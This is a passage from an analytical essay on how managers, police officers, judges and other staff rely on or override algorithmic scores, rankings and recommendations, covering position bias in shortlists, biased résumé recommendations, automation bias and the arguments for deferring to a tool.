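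Neither addition was a frame under the equivalence test, because each put a new number on the screen, and neither told managers what to charge. The comparison with last year may have helped them see that revenue could rise while stock remained unsold. It may instead have made them anxious about falling behind, and following the software was the obvious way to catch up. The adherence figures would be the same in both cases.

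### Naming the move or flagging the moment

A tool can also flag an important decision without recommending an answer. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this approach with giving the answer, using about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, software revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it only marked such moments as important (an attention signal). Participants also played some games without help.

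Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals improved the critical move more than attention signals did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, which they played without help. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one participant: "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals led to better play afterwards, and they gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Novices benefited much less from them, presumably because knowing that a moment is critical helps little if you can't find the move.

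A chess engine recommends the move that is best with perfect play, but a player who can't follow it up well may do better with another move. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tests advice that takes this into account. It measures a position's value as the expected result if play continues from there, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 0.9 with perfect play but only 0.5 when this player continues, and another leads to one worth 0.7 with perfect play and 0.6 when the player continues. A strong engine recommends the first move, while the paper's method recommends the second, using a model trained on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating will continue. In a test with 20 players and 600 games, this advice helped weak and intermediate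 players more than the engine's did, and helped strong players about as much.

That tool calculates a value but still recommends a move. A true value signal would show players the 0.5 and the 0.6 and let them choose, much as a bare score does in hiring. Neither experiment tested such a signal. The attention signal gave players even less information, since it didn't show whether they were winning or losing. The chess results therefore give little support to the idea that managers do better with scores than with recommendations.

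### What the manager can still do with the display

A display improves understanding when it presents a fact in the form needed for the decision. For a manager weighing the cost of a departure, "20% chance of leaving" is more useful than "80% chance of staying" because she has to multiply the chance of leaving by that cost. A company can check whether the wording also influences decisions by showing one version to a randomly chosen half of its managers and the other version to the rest. If the two groups interview similar applicants at different rates, the company should probably show every manager both versions.

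A tool that shows a label or names an action makes part of the judgement for the user. This can be the right choice. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who is told to change course to avoid a collision and has no time to weigh alternatives. A company may also want all its branches to apply one standard of acceptable risk, and a red band is a reasonable way to show it, provided that managers don't mistake this policy for a finding about the applicant.

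Showing a label without the percentage can hurt the manager's decision when she knows something the tool doesn't. Suppose she thinks one applicant's predicted chance of leaving should be about ten points lower because of a branch closure in his past. If the company's limit is 50% and the screen shows 55%, her correction brings him under the limit. If it shows 95%, he is still over it. If it shows only a red label, she can't tell whether her correction would bring him under the limit.

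## Ranked recommendations and shortlists

A risk label describes one applicant, but hiring software usually also ranks the applicants. The ranking can affect the manager's choice even if every score is accurate and clearly worded. The software determines which applicants appear on the list, their positions affect which files she opens, and a strong file near the top can become the standard against which she judges the rest.

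### The position-based model

Researchers who study web search often use a position-based model, which splits the chance that a reader picks an item into two parts:

chance of selection = chance of examination × chance of selection once examined

*Position Bias Estimation with Item Embedding for Sparse Dataset* (2023) states that the model assumes an item's chance of being examined depends only on its position, not on the other items.

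Suppose a tool ranks three equally good applicants. The manager is less likely to open a file the lower it is ranked, and she invites half of the applicants whose files she opens.

| Place on the list | Chance that she opens the file | Chance that she invites the applicant once she has opened it | Overall chance of an invitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
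| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The applicant at the top is three times as likely to get an interview as the one at the bottom, although the manager would judge them alike if she opened both files. Even if the bottom applicant were so strong that the manager would invite him every time she opened his file, his chance of an interview would be 0.30, still below the top applicant's 0.45. If the software leaves him off the list, she will never open his file, however strong it is.

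The assumption about examination is often too simple. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) describes an alternative, the cascade model, in which the reader works down from the top and stops at the first item she picks. If a manager needs only one person and accepts half of those she considers, the chance that she turns down the first two applicants and reaches the third is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the first two are weak and she would accept each only one time in ten, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The third applicant's chance of being considered therefore depends on how strong the first two are. The cascade model probably suits a manager filling one post in a hurry, and the position-based model suits one who is collecting several names.

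### What happens when the order is random

In ordinary records, the effects of position and quality are hard to separate, because a good ranking puts the better options at the top. The hotel-booking site Expedia avoided this problem by showing some customers hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of them with random lists.

On the random lists, customers clicked on hotels in the top five positions about six percentage points more often than on similar hotels below twentieth position. Once they had clicked, they were about equally likely to book whatever the hotel's position. The position-based model predicts this pattern, since position affected what people examined but not what they then chose. On Expedia's own lists, customers were also more likely to book the higher hotels after clicking on them. The site's ranking evidently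 contained information about what people wanted, so attributing the whole difference between top and bottom to position would overestimate position's effect.

Customers might click on the top hotels because looking further takes effort or because they expect the best hotels to be there. To separate these explanations, Ursu used advertisements for unnamed discount hotels, which appeared in fixed positions on most lists. An advertisement in fifth place pushes the fifth hotel down to sixth without changing its order among the hotels, so it shouldn't change what customers expect of that hotel, but they still clicked on it less. Ursu concludes that position affects clicks because looking further takes effort, although the advertisements might also have distracted people. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92, which is lower than in earlier studies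 that didn't randomise the lists.

A hiring manager's position is quite different from a hotel customer's. The customer spends his own money and can close the page, and the data include only searches with a click. The manager has to fill the post, may have a duty to consider every applicant, and knows that the software has sorted them by their chance of staying. She therefore has more reason than the customer to read the order as advice.

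Employers in an online labour market are a closer match to decision-makers in organisations. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, studied a platform that let freelancers bid for the top three places on an employer's list of applicants. The platform randomised whether each employer's list took account of the bids and whether a label showed who had paid. Freelancers who bid were stronger applicants, and employers hired them about twice as often as the others even when the bids had no effect on the list. After the researchers subtracted that difference, top placement alone raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 32.5%, and the label added another 8.3 points.

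As with the hotels, the effect came at an early stage. Boosted applicants got more interviews but, once interviewed, were no more likely to be hired. Employers made no more hires in total, so the boosted applicants took jobs that would otherwise have gone to others. The 32.5% applies to people who chose to pay for a boost. A weaker applicant moved to the top might gain less, because employers would notice the weakness in the interview.

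### How the opened files compare

Both experiments suggest that managers judge a file on its merits once they open it, but closer studies of shortlisting make this less certain.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked 142 online workers in Europe to pick one or three applicants from lists of 10 or 20, for ten jobs each. For jobs where the researchers had designed all the applicants to be about equally suitable, the bottom half of the list received 31% of the picks, compared with the roughly 50% expected if order had no influence. For jobs with a wide spread of ability the figure was 18%, but weaker applicants were mostly lower on those lists, so sound judgement explains much of the shortfall. The bottom half received 27% of picks when the screen showed full profiles and 22% when participants had to click to see the details. Telling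 participants that an AI had selected the applicants made no detectable difference.

The researchers also varied which ethnic group the list put first. Where position had a strong influence, a list that put European applicants first left non-European applicants 41% less likely to be shortlisted. Putting non-European applicants first only brought the two groups level, though it should have produced a similar gap in their favour if position were all that mattered. Participants were apparently either skimming past the non-European names at the top or judging them more harshly.

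Fabris and colleagues then watched 12 people with recruiting experience think aloud as they worked. Most read from the top down. Some ticked the first strong applicant they found and compared everyone else with that person. Later applicants have to beat this favourite, which can be harder than meeting the job description. The sessions can't show how often this changed a choice. Four of the 12 said neither rank nor demographic information would affect them.

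The other people on a shortlist can also affect how a manager compares two candidates. In the earlier example, Ana has more experience and Ben is more likely to stay. Suppose the software adds Carla, who is as likely to leave as Ana and has slightly less experience than her, but more than Ben. Carla is plainly worse than Ana but not Ben, and her presence tends to make people favour Ana. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. It may change the manager's choice even if the manager never seriously considers Carla. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) is mainly about language models but notes that earlier studies found the effect in human recruiters too.

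Police fingerprint work provides a test of whether ranking still affects staff who have to read the whole list. A search system ranks possible matches for a crime-scene print, and an examiner then compares them with it. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave prepared lists to 23 qualified examiners, who believed they were doing their normal casework. The examiners had to compare every print on a list and reach a conclusion on each, making 55,200 comparisons in total.

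The position of the true match had no significant overall effect on how often fingerprint examiners missed it. They missed it 26% of the time when it was at the very top or very bottom of the list, and slightly more often in between. But they spent longest on the top print, and when they worked quickly they were more likely to miss a match that was anywhere else. They wrongly declared a match 49 times, mostly with prints near the top. Some of that clustering is natural, since the system puts the closest look-alikes first, and 37 of the 49 may have been clerical slips. On the 20-print lists that contained the true match, however, examiners made four false identifications, each time choosing a print ranked above the true match. Requiring examiners to check every print seems to remove most of the effect of position, but it can't guarantee that they check each one with equal care.

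### Biased recommendations in résumé screening

A tool can influence a shortlist without ranking applicants, by marking some as recommended. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people follow such marks when the tool favours one race. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. The jobs were either well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, or poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

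In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. Names and club memberships indicated race, and a separate panel had rated the four work histories as similar in quality. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which someone picked him. In the remaining tasks, participants chose three of the other four applicants, so they had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other.

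Participants did the first task without advice. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. To set the moderate bias, the researchers ran résumés through three real language models and copied how often the models preferred White applicants, which was about three-quarters of the time. They also reversed that bias to see whether people would follow a tool that went against the usual pattern.

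| Recommendations | Chose mostly White applicants, well-paid jobs | Chose mostly White applicants, poorly paid jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White applicants about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured White applicants about one-quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

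With balanced or moderately biased advice, people's choices matched the tool's preferences so closely that the researchers found no significant difference between them. People held back a little only when the advice was completely one-sided. (A few of the contrasts between moderate bias and no bias were not statistically significant, mostly for the poorly paid jobs.)

Participants always passed three of the four men, so choosing mostly White applicants meant passing both White men and one of the other two. When the tool recommended only White applicants for a well-paid job, the 90% figure therefore corresponds to pass rates of about 95% for White applicants and about 55% for equally qualified non-White applicants. Without bias, both rates would have been 75%.

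Some of this deference was reasonable in individual cases. If four applicants look equally good and one has to be rejected, a recommendation is as fair a tie-breaker as any, unless the user has reason to suspect it. The harm appears over many decisions, when every tie goes the same way. The experiment therefore shows that people don't correct a bias they have little chance of noticing, but not that they would follow a recommendation to pass over a clearly better applicant, which would be closer to automation bias.

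Doubting the tool gave limited protection against one-sided advice. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, such advice changed choices by only about 4 points on average when it fitted racial stereotypes, but by about 49 when it went against them. These people may have recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the other. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference, though these analyses were exploratory.

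One intervention, an implicit association test, had some effect. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words for high or low status, and many employers use it in bias training. The half of participants who took it before choosing applicants picked people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. They chose more Black and Hispanic applicants for the well-paid jobs and fewer Asian applicants for the poorly paid ones. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also varied with the status of the job, but the analysis didn't detect any variation with the recommendations. So the test may have made people rely less on stereotypes in general without making them more independent of the software.

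The participants had no stake in the outcome, and each met the tool only three times. A manager who uses one every week might learn its tendencies or stop checking it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with use.

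### The applicant nobody saw

Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could see every résumé, but at work the software may have removed most of the applicants before the manager looks at any.

Software can help managers fill jobs by suggesting candidates. In a field experiment, *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* found that employers with technical vacancies filled 20% more of them when a platform suggested people to invite, with no sign that they hired fewer of the candidates it had not suggested. A cutoff, by contrast, removes candidates from the manager's choice. Suppose the software shows the manager only ten of forty applicants and automatically rejects the one in 25th place. The manager never considers him, and whoever set the cutoff probably did so before he applied, so it is likely that neither of them decided to reject him.

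Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, gives a case from New Zealand, where employees have 90 days to raise most grievances with an employer. A man who lost his job 80 days ago calls a law firm. Its intake software applies the firm's criteria and turns him away, and no lawyer hears about the call. Ten days later his time runs out. The software has settled the matter for him, though the firm may regard it as doing administration. Strydom argues that a shortlist likewise settles the matter for the people left off it, since the manager who signs it off sees only the names on it.

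Nobody can read every application for a popular job, and employers have always used rules that exclude people unseen. But when an advertisement asks for a driving licence, the manager and the applicant both know about the rule, and either can argue that the job doesn't need one. The basis of a ranking score is harder to see. Most of the recruiters whom Fabris and colleagues interviewed guessed that the list was ordered by experience or matching skills, when it followed a combined rating of suitability. A manager who makes that mistake may stop reading after ten files because she thinks everyone further down has less experience.

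It also matters whether the manager or the software chose the stopping point. If she can see all forty names and stops after ten because she has found six good people, she has judged that another file isn't worth her time. She may be wrong, but she can read on. If the software shows her only ten names, she can't make that judgement. Many philosophers think autonomy requires adequate options, and she can't tell from the shortlist whether hers are adequate.

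Override logs record only disagreements about applicants a reviewer has seen, so they don't measure how a shortlist limits the reviewer's choices. Suppose software automatically rejects thirty of forty applicants and recommends the other ten to a reviewer, who interviews seven and turns down three. If the company counts only the ten she saw, her override rate is 30%, and she looks like an independent judge. If it counts all forty, treating each automatic rejection as a recommendation she accepted, the rate is 7.5%. Neither figure shows how many of the thirty she would have interviewed.

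### When outcomes seem to confirm the ranking

The company may not catch a bad ranking by checking how its hires turn out, because it has outcomes only for people it hired, and the ranking helped to decide who they were.

Suppose hiring software ranks forty applicants who each have the same 80% chance of staying for a year, so the ranking is worthless. The company hires five of the top ten, and four of them stay. Five people from the bottom ten would probably have done just as well, so this result isn't evidence that the ranking works. If the vendor then retrains the software and counts everyone who wasn't hired as a failure, the training data will contain four successes from the top ten and none from the other thirty. The software will learn to prefer people who resemble the old top ten.

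Outcome data can still expose one kind of error. If the software overrates applicants, some of them get hired and leave early, and the company may notice. The company learns nothing from applicants the software underrates, because they go to work somewhere else. Over time, the company will tend to correct the ranking where it overrates applicants but not where it underrates them.

Managers' choices create a similar problem if the software learns from them. In the example of the three equally good applicants, the one at the top received three times as many invitations as the one at the bottom. Software that treated invitations as a sign of quality would keep him at the top. The position-based model suggests a correction, which is to divide each applicant's invitation rate by the chance that the manager opened the file:

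0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.30 ÷ 0.6 = 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5

The three come out equal, as they should. The vendor needs to know the chances of examination, which it could estimate by shuffling the order for some managers. For applicants below the cutoff, however, the invitation rate and the chance of examination are both zero, so dividing one by the other gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Even careful evaluations can be limited to the candidates a system displays. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) reports a live test that randomly assigned employers to an old or a new ranking system. The new system raised the "keep rate", the share of displayed candidates whom employers kept after review, by about 7%. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that employers preferred the candidates the new system displayed, but it can't show whether either system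 left out better ones.

To find out how lower-ranked applicants would perform, a company has to interview or hire some of them. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that shows recruiters a second table of candidates whose rank is especially uncertain, and lets them choose how many of these to see. Strydom recommends regular audits that concentrate on rejections. Reading rejected files would show whether the manager agrees with the software, but not how the applicants would perform.

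Interviewers who know applicants' scores may also see what they expect. In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment on AI-conducted job interviews, the hiring managers received only a résumé and didn't know whether the recruiter had used the AI's report. A company could similarly withhold the ranking from its interviewers and have them also see a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cutoff. It could then compare these applicants with the shortlisted ones without the ranking influencing the interviewers' judgments.

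## Deference: when following a tool is sound and when it is a mistake

Suppose a company tests its hiring software for a few years and finds that it picks better workers than the manager does on her own. She then has good reason to defer to the software, which means accepting its answers without working out her own. People defer to pharmacists, mechanics and railway timetables every day, and usually nobody thinks worse of their judgement for it.

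Applied to a single applicant, the argument for deferring has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool is more accurate than the manager on cases of this kind.
2. This applicant's case is of that kind.
3. The manager has no relevant information that the tool lacks.
4. So the manager should adopt the tool's answer.

Any of the premises can be false while the other two are true, and the conclusion goes slightly further than all three together.

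### What the tool is more accurate at

VioGén, a risk-assessment tool that Spain's Interior Ministry launched in 2007, shows why calling a tool "more accurate" needs some care. When a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner, a police officer fills in an online form. One question, quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), is whether she has told him in the last six months that she means to leave. A formula turns the answers into one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018) lists the protection for each level, which ranges from advice, through occasional phone calls at "low", to a permanent guard at "extreme".

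Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, sets out the results of a study that followed 407 cases for three months. The study merged the five levels into two:

| VioGén's result | New report of violence | No new report | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some risk | 17 | 179 | 196 |
| No risk | 3 | 208 | 211 |

VioGén was right in 225 of the 407 cases (55%). An officer who answered "no risk" every time would have been right in 387 (95%) but would have protected nobody. VioGén put 17 of the 20 women who later reported new violence into the "risk" group. It also raised 179 apparent false alarms, though some may have been correct, since police protection could have prevented an attack and not every woman reports one. The first premise should therefore be about how much harm the mistakes do, not just how many there are. A tool that makes more mistakes than its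 user can still deserve deference if the user's mistakes are much worse.

The premise also compares the software with one particular manager. Software that outperforms the average manager may still perform worse than she does, and she can't tell whether it does from how confident she feels.

### Whether this case is like the others

A tool's accuracy on past cases may not carry over to the next one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied pathology staff working with software that estimates what share of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. The researchers trained the software on breast cancer images from one collection, then used it on images from three collections, one of which covered colorectal cancer. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

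Hiring software trained on permanent staff might score applicants for a seasonal post inaccurately. Bad data can also produce inaccurate scores. If the software records a promotion as a change of employer, it will score a loyal applicant as likely to leave, and its good record with correctly processed files is no reason to trust that score.

Every case differs from past ones somehow, so a manager who wants to overrule the tool can always find a difference. A difference should count only if it gives her a reason to expect the tool to do worse than usual. The fact that a post is seasonal gives her such a reason, but an applicant's unusual hobby probably doesn't.

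### Facts the tool lacks

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of private information in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula's prediction.

The broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula because it is certain, nearly settles the matter, and is plainly missing from the formula. Most private information is weaker. A manager may know that an applicant left a job after two months because the branch closed, but that doesn't guarantee he will stay in this one. She may also count the closure twice. If the software already disregards jobs that ended because an employer closed a site, raising the applicant's score would make it less accurate.

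Even if all three premises hold, they support adopting only the tool's prediction, because its track record covers only predictions. They don't show that its recommendation gives the right weights to hiring a bad candidate and losing a good one. If the company has set those weights, a manager who applies them is following an instruction, not deferring to better knowledge.

### Overriding in one case out of ten

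The third premise can fail often enough to matter even when the tool is better overall. Suppose the software is right about 80% of applicants and the manager about 70%. One applicant in ten has already worked for her as a temp. She is right about 95% of these people, while the software, which has little to go on, is right about 50%. Out of 1,000 applicants, the correct decisions are:

| Who decides | 100 former temps | 900 others | Total |
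| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Manager | 95 | 605 | 700 |
| Manager for former temps, software for the rest | 95 | 750 | 845 |

The manager gets 84.5% right, more than either she or the software can alone, when she uses her own judgement only on the former temps.

The result depends on her recognising the right cases, but she needn't be perfect at it. Each former temp she decides on herself gains 0.45 of a correct decision on average (95% against 50%). Each of the others costs about 0.16, because there the software is right 83.3% of the time and she is right 67.2%. She therefore comes out ahead as long as former temps make up more than this share of the cases she takes over:

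0.161 ÷ (0.161 + 0.45) ≈ 26%

The calculation assumes that the other files she takes over are typical of the 900. The test is easy to apply to former temps, because she either knows the person or doesn't. A vaguer category, such as "applicants I have a strong feeling about", could easily drop below 26%.

This excellent manager would look almost passive in the company's log. If the decision is yes or no and her errors are independent of the software's, she would disagree with the software on about 50 of the 100 former temps. She accepts all its other answers, so her acceptance rate is 95%. A colleague who reversed 50 of the software's answers at random would have the same acceptance rate but get only 77% of decisions right.

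### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to the manager's own reasons when she defers. In the classic account, given by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. The directive then replaces the reasons it was based on, which Raz calls pre-emption. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, her job is to weigh their arguments, and going to her is pointless if one of them weighs the same arguments again before deciding whether to comply.

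In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extends the idea from action to belief. She argues that if a person is more likely to reach the truth by adopting an authority's belief than by working the question out herself, that belief should replace her own reasons on the question. The case for this is partly practical, because a manager who follows software since her own judgement is weaker, but overrides it when she strongly disagrees, is still using that weaker judgement to choose the exceptions.

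On the rival view, the manager should treat the tool's answer as evidence, perhaps weighty, and believe whatever her total evidence supports. Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), objects that pre-emption leaves people with no grounds for rejecting an authority's outrageous claim, because they have already set aside the reasons they would use against it.

Raz's partial answer is to distinguish clear mistakes from large ones. If a long column of figures contains exactly one fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong. But an error of thousands may be impossible to spot without redoing the sum. People can refuse to follow an authority's clear mistakes and still leave the rest of the reasoning to it. If the software rejects an applicant for lacking a driving licence and a copy of the licence is in the file, the manager can overrule it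 without judging anything else about him. The former temps are a similar but less obvious exception, since the manager recognises the kind of case before she looks at the merits.

Deferring to a tool and weighing its opinion against one's own often lead to the same decision. Suppose that, over 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a tool is right 80% of the time, a manager is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 620 cases and are right in 560 of these, or 90%. They disagree in the other 380, where the tool is right 240 times and the manager 140. So even if she weighs both opinions, she should side with the tool whenever they differ, unless she has a special reason not to.

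If she sets her own view aside, every answer looks 80% likely to be correct. If she keeps it as evidence, the tool's answer is 90% likely to be correct when she agrees and only 63% likely when she doesn't. That is useful if she can offer some applicants a second interview, because she can choose those on whom she and the tool disagree. But she has to judge all 1,000 cases herself first, and saving that work may be why the company bought the software. She may also weigh the evidence badly. Someone who consistently gives her own opinion too much weight would do better to always follow the tool, even if her opinion is real evidence.

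Philosophers also dispute whether software can be an authority in this sense. Zagzebski's account concerns what an authority believes, and it is doubtful that a scoring formula believes anything. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that software can be an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue against such claims in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They hold that expertise requires understanding, which they think AI systems lack however accurate they are. In their view, only a person combined with a system she has learned to use well can be an expert.

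People can sensibly rely on some tools that lack understanding, such as thermometers. That lack matters more for the second premise. A human specialist who gets a case outside her field will often notice and refer it to someone else. Scoring software will score the seasonal post like any other unless its developers have built in a check, so the manager has to notice the difference herself.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

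Automation bias means following a tool's output when the available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Psychologists call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A bad outcome alone doesn't establish either error. If everything a manager could have known supported the tool's answer, she was right to follow it, even if it turned out to be wrong.

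Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure commission errors among specialists. Their 28 participants, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this first unaided, and again two weeks later with the software's estimate on screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

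In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the software. Of these changes, 29 went from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6 to 11% in earlier medical studies. But that rate is a share of all aided estimates, and the software was often right, so the share of its errors that led an expert to abandon a correct answer must be higher.

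The crossings did slightly more harm than good, but the estimates improved overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Software can bring many estimates closer to the truth while moving a few to the wrong side of a line that matters for treatment, so the hospital's judgement of it may depend on whether it measures average error or crossings. There were 19 harmful crossings in each condition, but the estimates in those crossings were further from the truth with the countdown (28 points on average, against 19 without it).

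Some of the 38 may not be automation bias. A second look at a hard image can change someone's answer even without software, and nobody repeated the task unaided for comparison. The same experts also tended to reject the software's suggestions when these contradicted their first answer, whether or not the suggestions were correct. More experienced participants relied on the software less, which was sound only where their judgement was better than the software's.

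Algorithm aversion is the mistake of rejecting a tool's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, and make errors, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seem to have held the model to too high a standard, since a tool only has to be better than the person who would otherwise decide.

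A third pattern, selective adherence, means following advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it when it doesn't. Someone who does this can still have an ordinary override rate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. In all three, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic groups, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the tax authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm against parents claiming childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that this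 had made officials more wary. The sceptical participants in Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment tended to do the opposite, resisting mainly the advice that fitted a stereotype, so it is hard to predict how a given group of staff will respond.

### Where the 95% figure for VioGén comes from

Critics of VioGén often argue that Spanish police defer to the software too much, citing the figure that officers keep its risk level in 95% of assessments. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *IA que sugiere soluciones*, credits the figure to an audit by Eticas and concludes that human supervision has become a formality. But Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took the figure from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona. The Interior Ministry's book, by González Álvarez and colleagues, cites the same work for agreement of around 95%, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts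 to forecast gender violence* (2020) also refers to a study from 2014. Sánchez López (2019), in *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia de género*, gives the full reference for Zurita Bayona's work, a doctoral thesis at the Autonomous University of Madrid.

The figure describes VioGén as it was in 2014 or earlier. The ministry brought in a new form in 2016. In 2019 it added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, which can automatically raise a case's risk level. In January 2025 it introduced another protocol through the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which, according to Sanz Gallardo, drops the "no risk" category. Officers may now accept the tool's results more often or less often than they did in 2014.

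Eticas also moves from a claim about 95% of assessments to a claim about 95% of officers, but the first doesn't imply the second. If every officer changed the result of one assessment in twenty, 95% of results would stand, but no officer would have accepted every result.

Even for 2014, the number doesn't show that officers had stopped thinking, because much of their judgement goes into the form. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item requires the officer to make a judgement first, for instance about whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or whether sex was forced. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer such questions accordingly, and will then usually agree with the resulting risk level.

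The rules on changing the level also affect the rate. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues report that officers can raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks it is too high must leave it unchanged, which is recorded as agreement. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) nevertheless describes a case in which officers mistakenly overrode the tool, lowering the level from "low" to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. In 2020 a court ruled against the ministry over the poor protection the woman received.

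Other facts point towards too much deference. The screen shows the officer the automatic level and asks whether she agrees, and she has to give reasons if she doesn't. As with other defaults, some officers may leave the level in place to save effort. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question VioGén less as their workload grows. Good data on this would be much more informative than the 95%, because a heavier workload doesn't make the software more accurate.

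Sanz Gallardo also cites a New York Times count of 247 women killed after VioGén had assessed them, 55 of whom it had rated as "low" or "negligible" risk. These were terrible errors, but the count doesn't show how many of them an officer could have caught. Killings after a report are very rare, about one in ten thousand by the estimate of a psychologist who helped to run VioGén, so an officer who accepts a low rating will almost always be right. To find automation bias, someone would have to check the 55 files for evidence of greater danger that the officers already had when they accepted the rating.

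### Merchants and judges who override often

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that users have good judgement. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power...*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car-parts retailer where software advised merchants on which products to stock. They report that the merchants overrode 48% of the advice and that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

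Overrides lowered profitability overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The damage came from older products, as we would expect from the second and third premises. The software has a long sales record to use for a part that has sold for years but only a short one for a newer part, and a merchant may know which cars are about to need the newer part. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit by letting merchants override the software only on newer products, much like the manager with her former temps.

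In bail decisions, whether deference is sound depends on the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated how well judges do when they override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed methods to account for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

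The argument for deference looks sound for nine judges in ten, but for the tenth it fails at the first or third premise. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant private information, while the weaker ones were more likely to overreact to highly salient events. Those events are presumably the ones that seem most like good reasons to override the tool. A judge can't easily tell which group she belongs to, because a vivid detail may make her feel well informed whether or not it predicts anything. A court could give her a rough answer by recording each judge's overrides and the outcomes. Banning overrides would prevent many errors by the majority, but it would also lose the corrections made by the better judges.

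### What screeners did when the scores were wrong

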